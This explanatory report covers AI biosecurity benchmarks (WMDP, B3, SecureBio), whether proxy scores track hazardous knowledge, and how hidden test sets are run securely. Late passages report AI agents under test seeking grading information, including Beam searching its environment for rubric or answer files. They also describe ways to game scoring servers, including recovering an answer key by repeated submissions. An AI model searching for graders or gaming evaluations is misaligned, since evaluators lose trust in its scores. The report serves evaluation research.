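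The finished set has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. An overall score would mostly reflect cybersecurity, so it makes sense that Li and colleagues report the three subjects separately. The chemistry score is the least precise. For a score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about five points either way in chemistry, compared with about two in cybersecurity.

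### Precursors, neighbours and components

Each question tests knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous knowledge. To see the difference, suppose the cake developer wants to publish a proxy test and the guild's secret is still the metal tin.

A *precursor* is something a person has to learn before they can acquire the hazardous knowledge. For example, Li and colleagues treat research on making existing pathogens more dangerous as a precursor to developing new viruses. The cake developer might ask, "Why does hot sugar turn brown?" A model that can't answer is unlikely to rescue a caramel layer, but many models that can answer will be unable to answer questions about the tin.

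A *neighbour* belongs to the same topic as the hazardous knowledge but is less dangerous. Li and colleagues use neighbours in chemistry, where questions on a single topic, such as synthesis, can range from harmless to very hazardous, and they collected questions near the boundary between the two. For the cake, a neighbour might be "Why does the jam in a layer cake sink?", since copying the guild's cake doesn't require jam. The developer assumes that a model trained on a lot of writing about pastry can answer questions about both fillings, and that other models can't answer questions about either. This assumption fails if a model was trained on a leaked guild manual but on nothing about jam.

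A *component* is one part of a hazardous whole. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a way to infect a machine, a trigger and a payload. Some components have ordinary uses, so Li and colleagues chose ones that are mainly offensive. Suppose the guild presses an unusual spiral into the crust of each cake. A question about making sponge would mostly measure ordinary baking skill, whereas a question about reproducing the spiral would measure a skill that few people except copyists need.

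A model's wrong answers about precursors and components are more informative than its right ones, because an attacker needs that knowledge but also needs much more. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence. If a task required ten facts and a model had an independent 80% chance of knowing each, it would know all ten only about 11% of the time.

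### The missing 489 questions

The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157 questions. The final version has 489 fewer, a 12% reduction that Li and colleagues do not explain.

Removing especially hazardous questions does not seem to explain the drop, because the Center had already excluded those when it announced the larger total. The missing questions may have been duplicates or had wrong answers, or someone may have decided later that they were too sensitive. In that last case, anyone who had downloaded the first version would still have them. The developers could have published how many questions they removed for each reason without revealing any of them.

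The change also makes scores harder to compare between versions. If removing those 489 questions was the only change, a model that scores 60% on the final version could have scored anywhere from 53% to 65% on the first.

### How the filter worked

At least two experts from different organizations checked the quality of every question. Experts in each subject flagged questions they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues immediately removed them. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts then judged whether each question in those subjects was sensitive. Outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with US export-control rules.

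The second stage alone required at least 3,362 separate judgments for the 1,681 biology and chemistry questions that remained after filtering. The cybersecurity questions, more than half of the benchmark, did not go through that stage. In biology, the process removed 122 questions, at most 9% of those written, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to test the proxy.

Li and colleagues do not report how often the two additional experts agreed, what happened when they disagreed, or how many questions each stage removed. The first-stage experts flagged questions using their own risk models, so their thresholds may have differed.

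Readers could use figures on reviewer agreement to estimate how many sensitive questions the reviewers missed. Suppose two chefs separately review the cake developer's proxy questions. One flags 40 and the other flags 30, with 20 on both lists. The second chef found half of the first chef's 40, which suggests that the second chef finds about half of all sensitive questions. The second chef's 30 would then be half of a total of about 60. Together the chefs flagged 50, so about 10 sensitive questions remain.

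Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same questions, which is likely if they have similar training. But the method needs only three counts, none of which would help an attacker.

### What outsiders can do with a public set

Because WMDP is public, outsiders can read every question and rerun the test on any model they can access. They don't need to write the software, because Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page, part of a public library of evaluation code, provides a ready-made version. *WMDP Benchmark*, the dataset's listing on the sharing site Hugging Face, shows about 25,700 downloads.

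Public questions also make it much easier to check validity. A virologist who thinks an answer is wrong can point to the exact question, and other specialists can judge whether it is. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, uses the biology questions and also tries to exclude answers that models reach through multiple-choice shortcuts. Researchers could not easily look for such shortcuts if the questions were hidden.

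A public test also makes part of the integrity check possible. If a developer drops inconvenient questions before calculating its score, someone with access to the same model can run the full set and find the discrepancy. However, the developer can still run several versions of a model and report only the most reassuring result.

Models may learn a test once it is published. WMDP had a related problem from the start, because the writers took many biology questions from open-access papers that were probably already in models' training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might therefore recognize a memorized fact without understanding it. GPT-4 scored about 82% on the biology questions in 2024, which left little room to distinguish later models. This may be one reason developers have moved to other biology tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still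 includes WMDP's chemistry questions, but its biology tests include several from SecureBio.

### What the questions give away

A set of harmless questions can still reveal what worries the people who wrote it. Li and colleagues concede that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". Its topics show which areas experts associate with weapons, and the number of questions on each topic roughly indicates their priorities. A malicious reader could use this to decide where to look, even if no question contained hazardous information.

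The other risk is that safe questions become sensitive in combination, as redacted fragments can. WMDP's expert reviewers judged the biology and chemistry questions one at a time, so they could easily have missed such combinations. The 1,273 biology questions alone form almost 810,000 pairs, far too many to check individually. It would be more practical to give one reviewer all the questions on a topic and ask for the most useful thing an attacker could learn from them together.

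Li and colleagues' main defence is that the material was already public. They describe the historical biology topics as available online and some of the research topics as previously published. They think a low-skilled person could find most of the knowledge on the more practical topics through routine online searches. They also consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas to include, and concluded that open disclosure was unlikely to add much risk.

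This defence works well for individual questions but less well for the collection, because selecting the relevant facts from a large literature can create an attention hazard. The collection cost over $200,000 to develop, partly because experts had to select those facts.

The argument is also in some tension with Li and colleagues' decision to include one area of biology in which they think wide public access to information could be harmful. They can defend this on the grounds that a question with its answer gives the reader one fact, whereas a model that knows the subject can explain the fact, adapt it to someone's circumstances and help when an experiment fails. That makes it reasonable to publish the question while trying to remove the knowledge from the model. But the distinction gets weaker as the number of questions grows, because a reader can learn a subject from a large enough set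 of questions and answers.

Publishing WMDP's questions helped researchers outside the large developers. Most earlier tests of this kind were private, and these researchers had little to work with when they tried to make models safer. Publication was probably justified, given how general most of the topics are. The case for it would be stronger if WMDP's developers had reported how well the filter worked and whether anyone had reviewed the questions as groups.

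### Publishing prompts without answers

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3, reduces the hazard in a different way. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that tests on harmless substitutes can misrepresent what a model knows about dangerous organisms. The public literature may contain less laboratory information about a bacterium associated with weapons than about a common one, but more about its history as a weapon. A model's training data on the two would then differ, so its knowledge of one might be a poor guide to its knowledge of the other.

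B3's 1,010 prompts therefore cover dangerous bacteria directly. To limit the hazard, B3 comes without an answer key. In the cake example, a developer following WMDP would ask about jam and publish the answer, while one following B3 would ask, "How can an amateur stop the caramel from collapsing?" and publish no answer.

| | WMDP | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | 1,010 open-ended prompts |
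| Subject | Knowledge close to the hazardous knowledge | Tasks on the path to a bacterial attack |
| Answer key | Public | None |
| Grading | Automatic | Experts rate each response |

B3 also comes in versions that replace the bacterium's name with "[Bacteria X]", one of which also blanks out locations. Testers fill in the blanks before running the prompts, so they can choose which organisms to test. The blanks hide little from an attacker, who could fill in the name of any well-known dangerous bacterium.

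Leaving out the answers makes the test much more expensive to run. A computer can grade WMDP almost instantly, whereas Ackerman and colleagues needed 15 experts to rate 942 responses in their pilot. The experts scored each response on five scales, including accuracy, completeness and the danger it would pose if made public. Each expert received roughly 200 to 400 responses, so each response got about three to six ratings. An outsider repeating the test would need to recruit another panel, and any difference in scores might come from the panel rather than the model.

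The prompts can still guide an attacker, perhaps in more detail than WMDP does. Ackerman and colleagues organized them by the tasks an attacker would have to complete, including tasks unrelated to biology.

Ackerman and colleagues also withheld the name of the model in their pilot. It was an open model that refused few prompts, and they thought publicizing its performance could create an information hazard. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the pilot on the same model, even if they obtain the prompts and recruit enough experts to grade the responses.

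## Whether proxy scores track the hazardous knowledge they stand for

WMDP's biology questions leave out the most dangerous material, so their scores are useful only if models that score higher also tend to know more of that material.

### WMDP's 122 private questions

Li and colleagues could test this because their filter had set aside 122 biology questions that experts considered too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the public and private sets before and after removing hazardous knowledge from it. Their unlearning method retrains a few of the model's layers to scramble its internal activity on text about dangerous biology while leaving its activity on ordinary text nearly unchanged.

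After unlearning, Zephyr's score on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Li and colleagues show the private scores only in a chart, and describe them as similar to the public scores before and after unlearning. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

The result is encouraging, but the test was weak. With 122 questions, the 95% margin of error is about ±8.5 points for a score near 64% and ±8.2 points for one near 31%, so "similar" scores could really differ by several points. Li and colleagues also tested only one model in two conditions. A straight line fits any two data points, so these results can't show how consistently proxy scores track hazardous knowledge.

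The scores after unlearning are weaker evidence than they seem that proxy scores track hazardous knowledge. A model that has lost a whole subject will score near 25% on any four-option test of it. Unlearning lowered Zephyr's score on the private questions, but it also sharply lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test's introductory virology questions, which few people would accept as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

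Suppose the cake developer removed all of a model's knowledge of pastry. The model's scores on jam and caramel would both fall sharply, but the developer still wouldn't know whether models with knowledge of jam usually have knowledge of caramel too. To find out, the developer would have to compare models that had learned different amounts about each.

### Answering without the question

The two sets could also produce similar scores for a reason unrelated to hazardous knowledge. Suppose the developer asks why the jam in a layer cake sinks and offers four answers: "the sugar", "the tin", "the oven" and "the jam is too thin to hold its place until the sponge around it has set". Many people would pick the last answer without seeing the question, because it is the longest and most specific.

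WMDP has the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. It also reports that three language models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% when shown only the answer options. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If each had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

The researchers set those 405 questions aside, which left 868. Subtracting 405 from each model's number of correct answers implies that, without the question text, the three models scored about 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining set, which is close to guessing. Another model might still find shortcuts that these three missed.

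The researchers also trained their own models, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. They used two filters, a weak one and a strong one that removed more text.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
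| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Without the shortcut questions, the unfiltered model's lead over guessing shrinks by about a third. On the full set, the strong filter seems to remove slightly more knowledge than the weak one, but that advantage comes entirely from the shortcut questions. On the other 868 questions, the model with the weak filter answered seven fewer correctly than the model with the strong filter, a difference small enough to be chance.

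The strong-filter row of the table doesn't add up. Its percentages imply 199 correct shortcut answers and 301 other correct answers, or 500 out of 1,273 (39.3%), but the table lists 39.9%. The difference is only eight questions and doesn't affect the comparison.

The 405 questions still measure some knowledge. A model that knows biology can sometimes rule out three options because they are false regardless of the question. The strong filter also cut the score on these questions by 24 points, which would be surprising if the models had relied only on the length and style of the answers. The 868-question set is probably the better measure, but it may leave out some knowledge that the full set tests.

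The private questions came from the same writing process, so they may contain the same kinds of shortcut. If so, a model could score similarly on both sets partly by using those shortcuts. Li and colleagues could check this by giving models only the answer options from the private questions and publishing the scores.

### What a sound validation needs

A better test would run a few dozen models from different developers on both sets, with the same settings. It should include both weak and strong models, and some whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data or made the model unlearn it, since a proxy is especially likely to fail on those.

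The evaluator can then calculate the correlation r between the public and private scores. An r of 1 means that all the models lie on one rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship. To get an approximate 95% interval for m models, the evaluator first converts r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(m − 3), and converts both ends back. If r is 0.9, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98 with 10 models and from 0.80 to 0.95 with 30. Several versions of the same model count for less than the same number of unrelated models, so the true uncertainty is often larger.

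Even a high correlation between proxy scores and private scores may be weak evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge, because stronger models do better on almost every test. The evaluator should therefore also run an ordinary biology test. If the ordinary test predicts the private scores just as well, the proxy adds no information about hazardous knowledge.

The evaluator also has to look at the models that depart from the trend. Suppose the cake developer writes 40 public questions about jam, keeps its 40 caramel-rescue questions private, and runs eight models on both sets.

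| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jam (public) | 8 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 26 | 28 | 34 |
| Caramel rescue (private) | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 33 | 32 |

The correlation is 0.97. On the best-fitting line, the danger threshold of 30 rescue answers corresponds to about 30 jam answers. Model 7 got 33 rescue questions right, more than any other model, perhaps because it had trained on a leaked guild manual. But it got only 28 jam questions right, so someone who saw only the public score would call it safe. The correlation is high because the proxy works well for the other seven models, six of which are far from the threshold.

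The developer could still use the jam test for screening. Given these eight models' scatter around the line, a new model with 24 or fewer jam answers would probably have fewer than 30 rescue answers, with a 95% prediction interval that ends just below the threshold. Any model with a higher jam score would have to take the private test. This rule would send model 7 to the private test, along with model 6, which is safe. It would still miss a model that had learned the guild's manual but almost nothing about jam.

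Publishing such a validation reveals little, because the evaluator can release the correlation, its interval and a chart of unnamed models without disclosing any private questions. Outsiders can reproduce the public scores in the chart only if the evaluator names the models, but naming them creates an attention hazard.

### SecureBio's milder and more hazardous tests

A pair of SecureBio tests comes closer to this design. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out overtly hazardous material, while the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, modelled on it, concentrates on high-concern pathogens. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test and 64.7% on the pathogen test.

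In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared experts with novices and found that people score higher on the test about the most dangerous pathogens than on the general virology test. GPT-5.5 does too, so its higher score on the pathogen test isn't enough to show that it knows more about those pathogens than about virology in general.

| Who took the tests | Virology test | Pathogen test |
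| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices without AI | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 52.0% | 64.7% |

The more hazardous test thus seems to be easier. Its questions may be less difficult, or easier to guess. In both tests the model has to select every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Tossing a coin for each statement gives a 1 in 16 chance of a fully correct answer with four statements and 1 in 1,024 with ten, so a test with more short lists would produce higher scores. The full virology test also includes images, while the pathogen test is text only.

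Comparing the model with experts doesn't establish whether its lead is larger on dangerous pathogens, because the answer depends on how the lead is measured. GPT-5.5 beat the experts by 34 points on the pathogen test and 30 on the virology test, but it scored 2.1 times as high as they did on the pathogen test and 2.3 times as high on the virology test. The experts also often answered questions chosen to match their specialty.

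Refusals can also make the two scores differ, because a model may refuse more of the pathogen test than of the proxy test. SecureBio reports that the earlier GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen test.

A better check is whether the same models do well on both tests. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models three times each on the 107 text-only virology questions and 100 pathogen questions. GLM-5.2 came first on the virology test and second on the pathogen test. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, tied for third on the virology test and came first on the pathogen test. The top two models on the pathogen test therefore also ranked near the top on the milder virology test. More general tests would have been a worse guide to Beam's pathogen ranking, since it came eighth on both SecureBio's molecular biology test and World Class Bio.

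There were exceptions, such as Inkling 1T, which came second on the virology test but was not among the top five on the pathogen test. However, only one point separated those five, and all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. With 100 questions, the standard error of each score is about five points, although some of that error cancels out when models answer the same questions. The rankings could easily change with a new set of questions. Including older and smaller models would widen the range of scores and make the comparison more informative.

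### From answers to laboratory work

Even the pathogen test measures only whether a model can answer questions, and someone who wants to do harm also has to carry out the work. The best evidence on that step is the randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on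 biology tests, including the virology test. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled people's chances.

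Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

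Zhang and colleagues tested models from about the same period on computer-based tasks and found a much larger effect. Across their tests, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. (They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio; accuracy rose about 3.5-fold.) On the virology test, novices with AI beat the experts. The group that took the question-and-answer tests had only ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast with the laboratory results is large.

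Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In one task the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

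A smaller exercise supports the same conclusion. Reflection AI gave 20 people without science backgrounds five hours to write a laboratory plan with help from either Kimi K3 or an early version of Beam. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero, although both models had scored at least 60% on the pathogen test. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the models may have refused some of the requests.

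The more steps separate a proxy score from actual harm, the less well it predicts that harm. If proxy scores correlate at 0.9 with scores on hazardous questions, and those scores correlate at 0.5 with laboratory success, then proxy scores correlate with laboratory success at only 0.45, assuming no other link between the two. These figures are hypothetical because no laboratory trial has covered enough models to estimate the second correlation.

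The trial suggests that a high test score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, but it doesn't show that current models are safe. Participants used models that are now well over a year old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes or explain practical work better. The trial could also overstate what novices can do, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory. Marshall and colleagues point out that such studies are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves. Occasional trials could still show whether the relationship between test scores and laboratory success has changed.

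### When developers train on a proxy

A proxy that worked for ordinary models may fail once developers use it as a target. Suppose the cake developer trains a model to give wrong answers about jam. The model's proxy score falls, but it can still rescue a caramel layer. A correlation measured before anyone trained against the jam questions would not predict this model's caramel ability from its jam score.

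WMDP is vulnerable to this problem because researchers also use it as a target for unlearning. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) found in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* that models with equally low WMDP scores after unlearning can differ widely in how much of the hazardous knowledge an attacker can recover.

Training can also raise a proxy score without adding the hazardous knowledge it stands for. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained models on deliberately false biology texts to suppress dangerous knowledge, but the models' proxy scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions. A developer who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models had learned real facts about dangerous biology.

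Even without such training, a proxy becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. If every new model gets all 40 jam questions right, the developer can't tell a model that would get 20 rescue answers right from one that would get 38. Models are close to the maximum on one of SecureBio's DNA design tasks. In Reflection AI's 2026 tests, three of the 13 models passed every completed attempt, and 11 solved all ten problems at least once.

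The best of the 13 models scored 61% on the pathogen test, so higher scores are still possible. But all 13 beat the expert reference of 31%, so a threshold set at expert level no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators could set a higher threshold, but they would need evidence that the new score corresponds to a meaningful increase in danger.

Replacing old questions gives scores some room to rise again, but the evaluator then has to revalidate the proxy. The July 2026 version of SecureBio's virology test has 279 questions, while the version GPT-5.5 took in April had 322. Beam scored 52.0% on the text-only part of the new version, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full older test. These scores aren't directly comparable because the two models answered different sets of questions.

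Evaluators can repeat the validation only if they still have hazardous questions that models have not trained on. If WMDP's 122 hazardous questions have stayed private, Li and colleagues could test a range of current models on them and on the 868 public questions with fewer shortcuts. Publishing each model's scores on both sets would show whether the public questions still track the private ones.

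## Running models against hidden test sets

An evaluator can let others test their models and get scores without revealing any of the questions. Suppose a baking institute has written 120 hidden questions about the guild's caramel cake, and a developer wants to test its new model on them. The institute wants to keep its questions secret, and the developer doesn't want to hand over its model. They have four ways to proceed.

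| Arrangement | Who sees the items | Who sees the answer key | Who holds the model weights | Who sees the outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The institute queries the developer's hosted model | Both | Institute | Developer | Both |
| The developer submits answers to a scoring server | Both | Institute | Developer | Both |
| The institute lends the set to an approved borrower | Institute, borrower and any company hosting the model | Institute and usually the borrower | Borrower or the company hosting the model | Borrower and any company hosting the model |
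| Both use protected hardware or encrypted computation | Institute | Institute | Developer | Whoever the two sides agree on |

### Querying a hosted model

The institute's software sends each question to the developer's servers, the model answers, and the institute marks the answers against a key that never leaves its own machines. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in roughly this way. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026. SecureBio could send questions and read answers but could not inspect the model's internals, an arrangement Charnock and colleagues call black-box access.

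The weakness is that the developer receives every question. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of research papers that tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have leaked test data to OpenAI by running their tests, for a total of about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks.

A developer can agree by contract not to train on the questions, and a "zero-logging" agreement commits it to keeping no record of them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such measures have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. But the questions still pass through the developer's servers, and the institute cannot see whether logging is off. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that questions could also end up in training data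 by accident, which a contract doesn't prevent.

If the model's weights are public, the institute can download them and run the test on its own machines, so the developer never sees the test. This is rarely possible for closed models. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

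Even a local test can leak if part of the setup runs elsewhere. If another company hosts the model that grades the answers, that company sees the answers and probably the questions. A model that searches the web also sends part of the task to the search provider. Reflection AI, for example, gave models a commercial search tool in one of its biology tests.

### Submitting answers to a scoring server

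Here the institute sends the developer all 120 questions without the answer key. The developer runs its model privately and uploads the answers, and the institute's server returns a score of 78 out of 120. This takes the institute little work because it needs no access to the model and only has to mark the answers.

But the institute cannot tell where the answers came from. The developer could have pastry chefs improve them, or submit answers from an older, weaker model to make the new one look safe. In either case, the server could score the answers correctly without measuring what the new model can do.

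The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a program that avoids this problem. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the program tests volunteered models on unseen data in an isolated environment. Because the evaluator runs the model, it knows which model produced the answers, and the developer doesn't need to see the questions. But the developer has to let its model into someone else's environment, which a company with valuable weights may refuse to do.

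### Borrowing the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio gives approved organizations access to its Virology Capabilities Test. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes the dataset as available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biological safety. SecureBio also licenses evaluations to several leading AI developers, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Under a three-year European Commission contract, SecureBio will help build the virology test into the Commission's own assessments.

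A borrower of a hidden test set receives the files, runs its chosen models and marks the answers itself. Reflection AI did this with a virology test set, using the version dated 24 July 2026. That version differs from the original, which SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes.

| Version | Text-only questions | Questions with images | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
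| Original | 101 | 221 | 322 |
| July 2026 | 107 | 172 | 279 |

SecureBio can't have made the new version just by deleting questions, because the text-only part grew. At least six text-only questions must be new or rewritten from questions that used to have images. SecureBio may have revised the test because it had noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key.

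Borrowers can easily get scores that look comparable but aren't. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on another developer's model, gives results for the original 101 text-only questions, while Reflection AI used the newer 107. Marking can differ too. The standard instructions asked models to reply in the form "ANSWER: $LETTERS", and some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, which the marking software treated as missing. Reflection AI sensibly removed the sign before marking, but a borrower who didn't would report lower scores for the same answers. SecureBio's public dashboard avoids such differences because SecureBio runs every model on it through one standard pipeline.

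Borrowers also seem to get the answer keys. Reflection AI marked its own virology answers and used SecureBio's explanations and grading rubrics for World Class Bio, the test of rare specialist knowledge. Under its July 2026 rules for assessing models, SecureBio does not share solutions or scoring information with firms, but this applies to private tests it runs for them and evidently not to every copy it lends.

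Each borrowed answer key adds a risk of leaks, possibly to the model being tested. An August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that AI agents under test had sought information about how they would be graded. In one of Reflection AI's biology tests, Beam searched the test environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers, but found nothing useful. A borrower can reduce the risk by keeping the key on a machine that the tested model cannot reach.

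### Protected hardware

In the fourth arrangement, the institute's questions and the developer's weights go into the same computer, but neither party can see the other's. The computer is a secure enclave, a machine whose processor encrypts everything in memory so that even its operator can't read it. The enclave can also produce a signed hash, a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure, which would go as follows in the cake example.

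1. The developer gathers its model's weights and the code that runs the model. The institute gathers its questions and marking code.
2. One side rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special control.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hash and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
4. If they need to fit their code together, they exchange mock versions, such as a toy model and some invented questions.
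5. Both sides upload their real files and code.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the software for this procedure, tried an early version in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Machine time accounted for 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the partners spent the rest agreeing what to run.

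In the 2026 pilot, both the model weights and the test prompts were secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that MLCommons held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons and cyberattacks, as well as subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

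Trask and colleagues do not report how the model scored. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organizations can run such a test, but not evidence about the model's safety. The prompts also seem to have tested whether the model would produce harmful content, not how capable it was.

AVERI also had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them, but in this pilot the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the evidence of what software was running. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model. Google told AVERI about the uninspected code, and AVERI accepted the setup. Renting the enclave from another company would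 remove Google from some of these roles.

A developer that sees no outputs also can't dispute the grading or study the model's failures to fix them, unless the evaluator shares some of the responses. Sharing them would reveal something about the questions.

### The cost of secrecy

Enclaves slow a model down, but estimates of how much vary.

| Source | Measured effect of the enclave |
| --- | --- |
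| Rajore and colleagues, H100 chip, 2024 | About 1% more time per item for Llama2-7B |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026 | 17.7% and 21.1% less output per second for two models |
| Asad and Grunseid, newer B200 chip, 2026 | About 1% to 3% less output per second |

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) gives the largest estimate of the slowdown from confidential computing. It reports that the model produced 21.1% less output per second, which would make a one-hour test take about 76 minutes. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a much smaller effect when the system was set up correctly, though they work for a confidential-computing company. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from an earlier NVIDIA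 article, not the pilot.

None of these slowdowns would matter much for a single test. Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. Model size is another obstacle. Their pilot used one graphics chip, but the largest models need many, and the earlier OpenMined report warns that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about a model.

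Encrypted computation removes the need to trust the hardware. The institute's and developer's computers exchange messages that look random and together calculate the model's answers, without either side revealing its data. Rajore and colleagues compared this method with ordinary computation and an enclave by running Llama2-7B, a small open model, on a 5,153-item language test.

| Method | Time per item | Time for the whole test | Data sent |
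| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary computation | 0.053 seconds | Under 5 minutes | 26 GB |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | Under 5 minutes | 26 GB |
| Encrypted computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | About 199,000 GB |

Encrypted computation took about 230 times as long as ordinary computation. The timings come from inputs of only 100 tokens (words or parts of words), but a current model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a hard question. Both sides must also know the model's architecture, and the fastest systems assume that neither side tampers with the procedure. For now, an enclave is more realistic for a frontier model.

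### What repeated scores give away

Each score a server returns reveals a little about its answer key. A test with 300 questions has 301 possible scores, so one score carries at most log₂(301), or about 8.2, bits of information. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) If each question has four choices, each answer contains two bits and the whole key contains 600. Recovering the key would therefore take at least 73 submissions (600 / 8.2).

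Recovering the key would take longer in practice. Scores for random guesses mostly fall between 60 and 90 out of 300, so each score reveals only about 5 bits, and recovering the key from random guesses would take at least about 120 submissions. A much simpler method is to change one answer at a time and watch the total. If changing the answer to question 1 from A to B raises the score, the correct answer is B. If the score falls, the correct answer is A, and if it stays the same, one more submission separates C from D. This method takes about 450 submissions on average.

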